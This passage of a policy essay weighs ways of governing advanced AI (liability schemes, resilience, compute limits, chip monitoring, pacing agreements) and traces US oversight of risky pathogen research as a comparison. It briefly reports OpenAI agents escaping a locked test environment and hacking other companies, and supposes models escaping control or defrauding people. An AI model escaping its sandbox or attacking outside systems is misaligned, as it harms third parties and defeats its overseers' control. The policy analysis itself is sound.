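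Koonin makes an exception that brings him close to the supporters of steering. He would seek international agreements against AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and lethal weapons that operate without meaningful human control. He thinks these applications are distinct enough from beneficial ones for a ban to be at least partly effective. The generality of AI is thus a stronger argument against sorting whole models into good and bad than against banning a few specific uses.

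### Private oversight and liability

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose one of these bodies and submit to yearly audits. In return, it would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) over what other people do with its models. A developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the protection. If a private body neglected its duties, the commission could revoke that body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection too. Ball hopes this would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

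He prefers this to relying on lawsuits against developers because juries without technical knowledge would end up setting the standards, and people who were harmed would tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates he cites, victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. He would still hold businesses liable for using AI carelessly, and a developer liable if its own model escapes during testing and defrauds people.

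Under the scheme, someone injured by a criminal's use of a certified model could no longer sue its developer for ordinary negligence, so the audits would have to be good enough to make up for the lost deterrence. The auditors would need to know the industry well, and many might come from it or own shares in it. Ball suggests divestment rules and limits on the number of such staff. Participation would also be voluntary, and a developer that expected few successful lawsuits might not join.

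### Making society better able to absorb harm

Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When self-spreading malicious programs began causing billions of dollars in damage on the early internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested programs automatically and paid outsiders to report flaws. Defenders also learned to use fuzzers, which find flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers were far better than unaided people at finding flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the software they were testing.

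The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer finds a way to make a program fail, while a model such as Mythos can also work out how to exploit the failure. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the earlier change was painful, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they don't expect this one to be smooth. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. In biology, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

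Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. Open-weight models follow the most advanced closed ones by only a few months, so restrictions on a leading developer cannot delay the spread of a capability by much more than that. For a longer delay, governments would also have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for a restriction if it rests on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the ordinary democratic process. They accept, however, that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

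Narayanan and Kapoor still support some regulation, including requirements for transparency and auditing, and legal protection for people who research AI safety. Koonin, too, would make developers in the United States keep detailed records of what their models can do and what has gone wrong, and share these records in confidence with a government body. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly rejected technological determinism, the view of history that Mechanize holds, and argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations are slow to adopt new methods.

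Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan develop that position by asking whether AI could transform society and whether slow-moving institutions limit how fast it does. They answer yes to both. They think determinists neglect the second question, and they count among the determinists some of the AI industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing the technology. They think defenders of the status quo make the opposite mistake by treating existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they would look for faster and more efficient ways to test drugs. They grant that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks and call it the most neglected defence today.

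Much of this programme is what supporters of steering mean by speeding up protective technology. A government that pays for AI to test a hospital's security has chosen to advance a defensive use, whatever it calls the policy. The two sides disagree mainly about slowing, including how long a restriction can delay a technology and how much power officials need to enforce it. Resilience is least convincing where a society could not recover from the first failure, as with the fast-spreading engineered virus that worries IFP.

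Resilience also depends on government work that has so far been done badly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American policy on resilience has been underwhelming. An order to a handful of AI companies may need only the president's signature, whereas protecting thousands of schools, clinics and utilities takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They suspect that this is one reason restrictions look attractive. Findings on critical infrastructure that Pendleton and colleagues published in December 2026 suggest that protection is still falling behind.

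## The case that only limits on general AI would hold

Ball and Koonin doubt that officials can sort AI into good and bad kinds, because one model does many things. Some people agree but conclude that governments should limit how general, capable and independent AI systems become, and largely leave narrow tools alone.

A narrow system does one task or a few related ones, such as recognising speech or playing chess, and its developer must retrain it for anything else. A general system can take on tasks its developer didn't have in mind when training it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) considers generality together with autonomy (independence of action) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is highly capable but narrow. A model that answers hard questions on any subject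 but takes no action is general and capable but not autonomous.

Aguirre, a physicist, thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the best people. Such systems could replace human workers entirely and might escape human control. He uses the term "Tool AI" for AI that lacks this combination and stays under human control, and he wants companies to build plenty of it.

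He would first write the distinction into liability law. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the developer had not been careless, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. A developer who showed that a system lacked one of the properties, or that people could reliably control it, would face only the ordinary rule, under which a victim must prove fault. Licensing would follow once governments had an agency to run it.

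### Measuring scale instead of purpose

The argument for limiting general AI is that one general-purpose model has many uses. A government that wanted to keep hacking skills like those of Mythos from attackers for another year would have to hold back the whole model, including any help it could give doctors or translators. Giving users different levels of access would be enough only while the model stayed on its developer's machines.

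Governments can use hardware to hold a model back. Advanced chips are scarce and very hard to make, whereas software crosses borders easily. Aguirre points out that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Peter Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is not the Matthew Barnett of Mechanize.) Training is therefore the easiest stage for governments to observe.

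Inspectors can also measure how much computation goes into a model, usually in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. The total depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they run and for how long. Inspectors don't have to guess the developer's intentions, because the total is the same whether the model is meant for curing malaria or stealing from banks.

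Koonin's complaint that training a model looks like forecasting the weather also applies here. Aguirre proposes building the checks into the chips, much as phone makers build in locks that make a stolen phone useless. A chip could produce cryptographic proof of the computation that went into a model, refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, or stop working when a licence runs out. Inspectors could check its location by timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres.

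Aguirre would require developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A thousand H100s, Nvidia chips common in 2025, would take about four months to do that many. He would ban training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations or running one faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. No developer had used 10²⁷ operations on a model when he wrote in March 2025. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so these limits would not affect it.

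*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set the limit a thousand times lower. Scher, Abecassis, Peter Barnett and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, wrote the paper. Under their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models like it, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

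The draft also requires anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft explicitly exempts safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades and must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

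### Asking for the option to slow down

Many employees of AI companies have asked for something more modest. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which reproduces the full text, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures a day later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement.

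The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and its abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they propose no threshold.

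Dean Ball, whose objections to targeting models by computing power appear above, signed the statement as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Other signatories already want a slowdown, and at least one opposes stopping. Because they disagree about slowing down, the statement is weak evidence for any particular limit, though it is good evidence that people close to the technology take the danger seriously. Only about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed, by one count that Mowshowitz quotes.

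Companies might slow down without a government if they feared disaster enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about their own profits. Each chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* somewhere in between. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, keeping pace with safety pays them at least as well as racing when

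λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

λ summarises the danger from racing, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed and a year of racing by both firms adds about 10% to each firm's profits. The danger would then have to reach about 5% a year before pacing paid better than racing. Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The public would presumably want firms to slow down long before the yearly chance of disaster reached 5%, which supports the employees' request for outside help.

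### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI as to halt it. Suppose a government wanted developers to train models only with certain safety techniques, or to be more careful with one category of research. It would have to know who was training what to be confident that they complied. It would also worry about falling behind, so it would want proof that rival countries were observing similar limits.

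The monitoring he has in mind would work as follows:

- governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres;
- equipment there would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training or tampering with the monitors;
- officials would track chip production so that new chips went only to those data centres;
- governments would restrict research that made the limits easier to evade;
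- each country would let others verify that it was doing all this.

Peter Barnett concedes that a government willing to accept much less certainty, and therefore less safety, could rely on lawsuits or company reports instead. His argument also applies only to restraining AI. A science agency can fund automatic software repair, or refuse to fund a dangerous experiment, without monitoring chips.

He would also allow some training for narrow, safe purposes, so inspectors would have to verify that a developer was doing only the approved work, which would require learning something about the training's purpose. If they could do that reliably, governments might use the same equipment to favour some kinds of general model over others, as supporters of steering would like. Otherwise, a halt would have to stop some harmless projects too.

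Peter Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and he rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. Some involve hardware. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips or keep inspectors out of military sites. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, but a small untracked share of a very large total could be enough to train a dangerous model. Developers are also learning to spread training across many separate clusters, each possibly too small for inspectors to notice.

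Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. Governments would then have to monitor everyone able to run the model, which might mean anyone with a few suitable chips. Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop training before such a model exists. He wants the same power over models that could substantially speed up AI research, even if they could do no great harm directly.

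Politics could also make it impossible to limit general AI. As people and armies come to depend on AI, limiting it would require giving up more, and AI companies would have more money and influence to oppose limits. Major powers may refuse inspections, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. A war between the United States and China would make an agreement nearly impossible.

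Nobody knows how many untracked chips would make a halt unworkable, so Peter Barnett does not say when the option will disappear. He therefore recommends less demanding preparations now. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and make developers report their models' abilities. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their main AI data centres are. These measures would be useful even to a government that never wanted a halt, though they would also concentrate computing power in fewer hands.

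### The cost of stopping

Aguirre admits that a limit on general AI would delay some benefits, such as cures, but thinks people would lose surprisingly little overall, because they have barely begun to use existing systems and scientists can achieve a great deal with good tools. If more general AI does turn out to have unique benefits, people can still have them later, but they could not undo a catastrophe.

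His reply has weakened since he wrote it. Fist, Khan and colleagues observe in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI now regularly makes breakthroughs in mathematics and surpasses people at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. General models do much of this work and have begun to take over specialised biology too. Delay would also harm people who die of diseases that faster progress would have cured in time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million could reasonably reject the delay.

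A halt would deny hospitals a better tool for repairing their software, but they could keep making repairs with existing models while attackers also waited for better ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology alone would be enough, partly because AI may be able to attack critical systems before anyone has secured them all. A halt would give defenders more time, provided that attackers couldn't get a better model from a country that ignored the halt.

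The power to track chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow and sharing control among countries.

### Falling computing needs

The computing power needed for any given AI ability falls each year, which weakens the case for measuring hardware. Peter Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year.

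The 16 chips that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about four weeks after three years. At the sixtyfold rate, one year of progress would cut the time to under two weeks. Governments could lower the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

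Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better methods as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for officials to interview them and watch for secret projects. These restrictions might slow progress considerably, unless AI systems learn to do the research themselves. But adding them would remove much of the simplicity that made a limit on scale attractive, because officials would have to decide which research makes AI more general and which merely improves a useful tool. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow but expect that these may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

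### Dangerous tools and the meaning of "narrow"

Some narrow tools are dangerous too. The drug-discovery program that listed 40,000 toxins ran on an old laptop, with far less computing power than any threshold governments have reason to consider. Aguirre accepts that an expert AI for virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and doesn't act on its own. A limit on general AI would therefore also need a list of dangerous specialities, and officials would again have to judge what a tool is for.

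Narrowness is also a matter of degree. Aguirre notes that greatly improving a system in one of his three respects tends to improve it in the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to make autonomous. Self-driving cars, a standard example of narrow AI, need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. A developer could also split a computing budget equally between general training and one speciality, producing a system that is hard to classify as either narrow or general.

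It is easier to test whether a model is narrow than whether it is harmful. A tester can give a model a hundred unrelated tasks and see how many it completes, without knowing who will use it or why. Officials would still have to choose a cut-off, and developers would have a reason to stay just below it. A threshold of computation avoids the argument over how many tasks are too many, but Aguirre acknowledges that computation is only a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk. He would therefore keep fixed numerical limits for the most extreme systems and use liability and licensing for the many unclear cases.

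Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with IFP, propose a narrower limit that would cover only the use of AI to automate AI research. If that research passed an agreed danger threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest projects to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would preserve more of the benefits than a halt would. It would also require technology for verifying how companies and countries use their chips. By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world are working on that technology. Fist and colleagues warn that without it, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Their plan also depends on telling risky AI research from safety research, which Gan found hard to do.

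## Can officials recognise dangerous research in advance?

American officials have been trying to tell dangerous biology research from safe research for more than twenty years, under better conditions than they would have with AI. Biologists who want a federal grant must describe an experiment before they do it, so officials can review the plan and refuse to fund it. Officials have still changed their definition of dangerous research several times, because earlier versions missed work that worried them, included work that didn't, or both.

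### From seven experiments to fifteen agents

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites the experiment in *High Risk Research* (2026) because it raised fears that terrorists could alter smallpox in the same way.

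Three years after the experiment, a committee of the US National Research Council under the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began: those that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a pathogen resist useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, let it infect new species, hide it from diagnostic tests or help turn it into a weapon. The Fink report did not limit its list to particular pathogens. It left most of the reviewing to scientists, with guidance from a new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. This works only if reviewers can guess what an experiment will do. To catch the mouse experiment, they would have had to notice from the researchers' plans that a virus meant as a contraceptive might also overcome a vaccine.

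In 2011 the advisory board reviewed two papers from projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers had made a few changes to the proteins of H5N1 bird flu that let it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, the board probably had not anticipated what a problematic paper would look like until it saw these two. Helping a pathogen spread had been on the Fink report's list for seven years, yet the researchers had finished the work before the dispute began.

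The government's first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) followed in 2012. It required special oversight only for projects that used one of 15 named agents or toxins, might produce one of seven effects, and could yield something that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to look for such projects among those they funded. A companion policy (Federal Register, 2014) set matching duties for the institutions that received the money. Researchers would flag a project, their institution would write a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency would approve the plan.

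The list of agents made the first step easy, because anybody can check whether a laboratory works with Ebola virus. But the list included no coronaviruses, even though the SARS coronavirus had killed more than 770 people.

### One proposal's route through the P3CO review

In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added the P3CO framework, which identified dangerous pathogens by what they could do instead of by name. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the framework defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. An enhanced one resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. If a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that a project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it had to send the proposal for an extra review. Viruses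 found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. The framework also did not cover surveillance or vaccine production.

One of the first proposals to go through this review concerned H7N9, another bird flu. Its title was "Mimicking evolution to define mechanisms of airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses". ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a web page of the HHS agency that coordinated the reviews, gives its history. Together with GAO's description of the procedure, it allows the following reconstruction:

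1. Peer reviewers found the proposal scientifically sound in 2013. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved with such pathogens, funded it on terms that allowed extra conditions later.
2. After the funding pause of 2014, the money went to other work under the same award.
3. In 2018 NIAID referred the proposal to HHS with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. Under NIAID's procedures, a programme officer first picks out proposals that may qualify, and a committee then decides which to refer.
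4. An HHS review group with members from several disciplines judged the proposal against eight criteria. It accepted the work on condition of changes that would increase the benefits and lower the risks, and found that no safer method would answer the question equally well.
5. The recommendation did not bind NIAID, but NIAID followed it. It wrote the changes into the terms of the award and released the money in 2019.

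To approve a proposal under the eight criteria, the group had to conclude that:

- independent experts had found the science sound;
- the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic;
- the potential benefits to society justified the risks;
- no equally effective and less risky method was feasible;
- the researchers and their institution could work safely and respond quickly to an accident;
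- they would publish the results responsibly;
- the type of funding allowed continuing oversight;
- the work was ethically justifiable.

Reviewers can learn much of what they need to know about proposed research from records, such as whether an institution has followed safety rules. But they have to predict whether a virus that doesn't exist yet could start a pandemic, and whether studying it would do more good than harm.

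The HHS group reviewed four projects. It accepted the H7N9 project and another on how bird flu spreads among mammals, both with changes. It rejected the pathogen-enhancing parts of the other two, which NIAID had referred in 2019 and 2024. NIAID then funded the rest of the 2019 project but no part of the 2024 one. GAO had earlier given a different account of the 2019 review, reporting that the group found the proposal acceptable with further precautions and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that involved no enhanced pathogen. In both accounts, NIH funded other parts of the 2019 project but not the enhancement work.

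This is modest evidence in favour of steering. Reviewers refused some experiments without shutting down all related research, as a selective policy must. But these may have been the easy cases. The second accepted project was titled "Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals", so a programme officer would not have needed unusual foresight to flag it.

### Proposals that never reached the reviewers

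There may have been only four projects because few researchers do such work. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reports that scientists with varied opinions agreed at a workshop that this work is a very small fraction of biological research. But funding agencies may also have failed to refer some proposals, and the review group could examine only those it was sent.

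GAO found that nobody had set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told its auditors that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. A proposal with a one-in-three chance of producing a pandemic virus would escape review under either reading. HHS officials acknowledged that the wording left room for subjective judgement. NIH officials considered it clear enough, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer a proposal if in doubt. GAO recommended a common standard in January 2023, but HHS had not adopted one by December 2025.

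HHS also kept the review group's members secret, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO therefore could not judge whether the group had the right expertise. HHS did not publish how the group applied its criteria either, so researchers could not learn from earlier decisions which projects would meet them. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), scientists complained that review was slow and opaque, and that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses. A count of four formal reviews leaves out any projects researchers dropped before applying.

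The best-known project that did not go to the group was a study of bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation. NIH officials decided that the framework did not cover it, for two reasons. Nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people, so the viruses did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or more transmissible in people.

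In the second year of its NIH grant, EcoHealth reported that it had built chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses. NIH then made it a condition of the grant that the researchers stop if a chimera grew faster than its parent virus by more than a certain amount. Officials chose growth as a warning sign because they had little data on how such new viruses would behave. A stopping rule is less demanding than a forecast because it only requires measuring what has already happened, but it depends on honest and prompt reports. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored the partners it paid, and moved to end that part of the grant.

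The rules also missed some privately funded research. The P3CO framework covered only applications for HHS funding. The DURC policies covered privately funded experiments only if they used one of the 15 listed agents and took place at an institution that received federal money for life sciences. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research enhancing dangerous pathogens was privately funded. If a company needed no federal grant and used no pathogen on the government's main control list, HHS might not know that its laboratory existed.

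### Lists and definitions by consequence

That control list belongs to the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may hold, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. The program legally binds both private and public laboratories, which must register, accept inspections and put their researchers through background checks. The arrival of a new virus exposed a weakness in the program, because the list covers only agents that officials have already identified.

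During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decided not to add the virus that causes the disease to its list of regulated pathogens. If it had, laboratories would have had to report every patient sample in which they found the virus, and only registered laboratories could have developed treatments with it. The law allowed CDC to exempt people from such requirements during an emergency for at most 60 days. Listing the virus would have obstructed the doctors fighting it, but the decision not to list it meant that research on the virus went without this oversight.

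CDC found a partial solution in November 2021, after an institution voluntarily told it about a planned experiment. Its new rule covered only viruses made by adding genes from the original SARS virus to the COVID-19 virus, so it didn't affect hospital laboratories. But in October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported a closely related experiment, a chimera of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The rule didn't apply because they had used nothing from the original SARS virus.

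Defining risky research by its consequences avoids naming pathogens one at a time. The White House moved towards this approach in May 2024 with a policy that would replace both the DURC policies and the P3CO guidance. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024) reported that the policy replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and added threats to crops and livestock. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) relayed a report from *Science* that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the previous year. The policy divided risky research into two categories, and the more dangerous one needed approval from a department-level committee.

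Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance. A broad definition can still be clear if officials also describe the experiments they have in mind, and the policy's drafters described these in more detail than their predecessors had.

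The policy barely had a chance to operate. In May 2025, as it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defines this as research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making the agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible (NIH, 2025). To specify which results count, the order reused the seven effects from the 2012 policy, but not its list of 15 agents. Officials who had used those effects to pick out projects for closer oversight now had to use them to decide which projects to refuse funding, whatever the pathogen.

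About half of the 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics.

### The July 2026 policy

The order also called for a new permanent policy, which took 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) runs to twelve pages and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It describes itself as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Seven outcomes can make research dangerous:

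- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making it resist useful treatments or preventives, or helping it evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

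The policy covers work with an outcome on this list only if the work could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or the loss of trade in an important crop. Without this condition, the policy would cover an enormous amount of biology, because its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can spoil food, such as ordinary bread mould.

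The policy then prohibits funding for projects that seek one of the seven outcomes, achieve it or have a "substantial risk" of achieving it. A project that "could potentially" lead to one counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it once an independent board has checked that it does not belong in the prohibited group.

The drafters tried to fix the fault that GAO had found in the 2017 framework. They explain that research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. That gives researchers a rough lower limit. But the drafters did not define "substantial risk", so it is unclear where the more important boundary lies, between work that needs a review and work that can't get money at all. An experiment with a one-in-twenty chance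 of making a virus spread more easily surely has a non-trivial likelihood of doing so, but researchers can't tell from the definitions whether the risk is substantial.

Two other passages make the boundary even less certain. A footnote calls for weighing any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, so the seemingly flat prohibition is not absolute. The policy also requires a plan for reducing risk before an agency may fund potentially dangerous research, but defines this plan as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance" of such research.

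The procedure relies first on the lead researcher, who must state in writing, before applying for federal money, whether the project meets either definition. A university official certifies the application, and the university attests that the researcher answered correctly. If the researcher answers that the work may be dangerous, the researcher and a university committee of at least five people analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the project, the researcher and committee must complete a fuller assessment, which goes to the board.

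A single board will serve the whole government, with experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The government must publish their names, in contrast to the secrecy around the HHS group. The board should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 if an agency requests an expedited review in an emergency or for national security. It must report publicly on its recommendations each year. The funding agency still makes the decision.

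The board may also audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers said their work was not dangerous, but it has no duty to audit any. The HHS group had no power to look for proposals that nobody had referred. If researchers wrongly answered "no" on 20 proposals in a year, a random audit at the 25% limit would include about five of them, and the auditors would still have to recognise what the researchers had missed or hidden.

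Researchers have strong reasons to take care, because they or their universities can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. A false statement may bring further legal penalties. If work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the change can itself lead to a funding ban.

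Universities that receive federal money must also evaluate their privately funded work against the definitions and report any that meets them, whatever the pathogen. The government only "strongly encourages" institutions with no federal funding to do the same, and it acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such work everywhere would take new legislation.

Published accounts give different deadlines, partly because the policy is dated 20 July 2026 but the White House released it on 28 July. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines are 18 October for agencies to set up the board (90 days), 17 November for agencies to issue guidance to universities (120 days), and 16 January 2027 for universities to set up their committees (180 days). However, the policy's opening section allows 180 days for agency guidance.

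The date for the board passed with little visible progress. In early December 2026, ASPR still wrote that a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that a private body runs for the government, would administer the board. Details would follow "at a later date". ASPR had posted no reviews. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had already explained that suspended work would stay suspended until both the guidance and the board existed.

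### Whether experts can agree on the cases

The fairest test of these definitions would give several experts the same proposals and see whether they agreed. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with published papers. They found nearly 20,100 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned "gain of function" and narrowed them to 145 that appeared dangerous.

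*Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary by a longstanding collaborator of several of the researchers, reports that more than 73% of the papers concerned human mutations and involved no microbe. It adds that, of the 145, 86 reported experiments, and only 15 of those met the seven criteria. The phrase "gain of function" is therefore a poor guide to danger, and it also misses some dangerous work. Godbold and colleagues also found 62 papers in which researchers had given a microbe a harmful ability by adding a gene from elsewhere, but only 12 of them used the phrase in the title or abstract.

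Three biodefence professionals, each with more than 15 years of experience, judged 22 papers on viruses. They agreed that nine described dangerous gain-of-function research and that six did not. They disagreed about the other seven, nearly a third. These were finished studies with known results, so officials reading proposals would have less information. But the researchers running the exercise had chosen papers that already looked relevant. The experts would presumably have agreed far more often about ordinary grant applications, because most biology doesn't come close to being dangerous gain-of-function research.

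Godbold and colleagues want reviewers to use a catalogue of genes with known harmful functions, which their group has been building for more than twenty years. Reviewers could consider what a gene does to its host, regardless of what the paper or organism is called. This would combine some of the clarity of a list with the reach of a definition based on consequences. It would help less when a harmful property comes from a gene that is not in the catalogue.

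Even if officials could predict exactly what an experiment would do, they might still not know whether to fund it. In a 2026 report, GAO treated work on self-spreading vaccines against Ebola in African wildlife as gain-of-function research of concern. The vaccines are meant to protect people by passing from animal to animal, so that nobody has to inject each one. Making them involves increasing a virus's ability to infect, so the project relies on the same property that worries regulators.

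Experts disagree about the benefits of more conventional studies too. Of the eight whom GAO interviewed, seven thought that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens. Four thought it had helped lead to vaccines or treatments, and four disagreed. Reviewers therefore have to decide whether the benefits justify the risks when the harm may never happen and experts dispute whether the benefits exist.

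### Critics and defenders of the new policy

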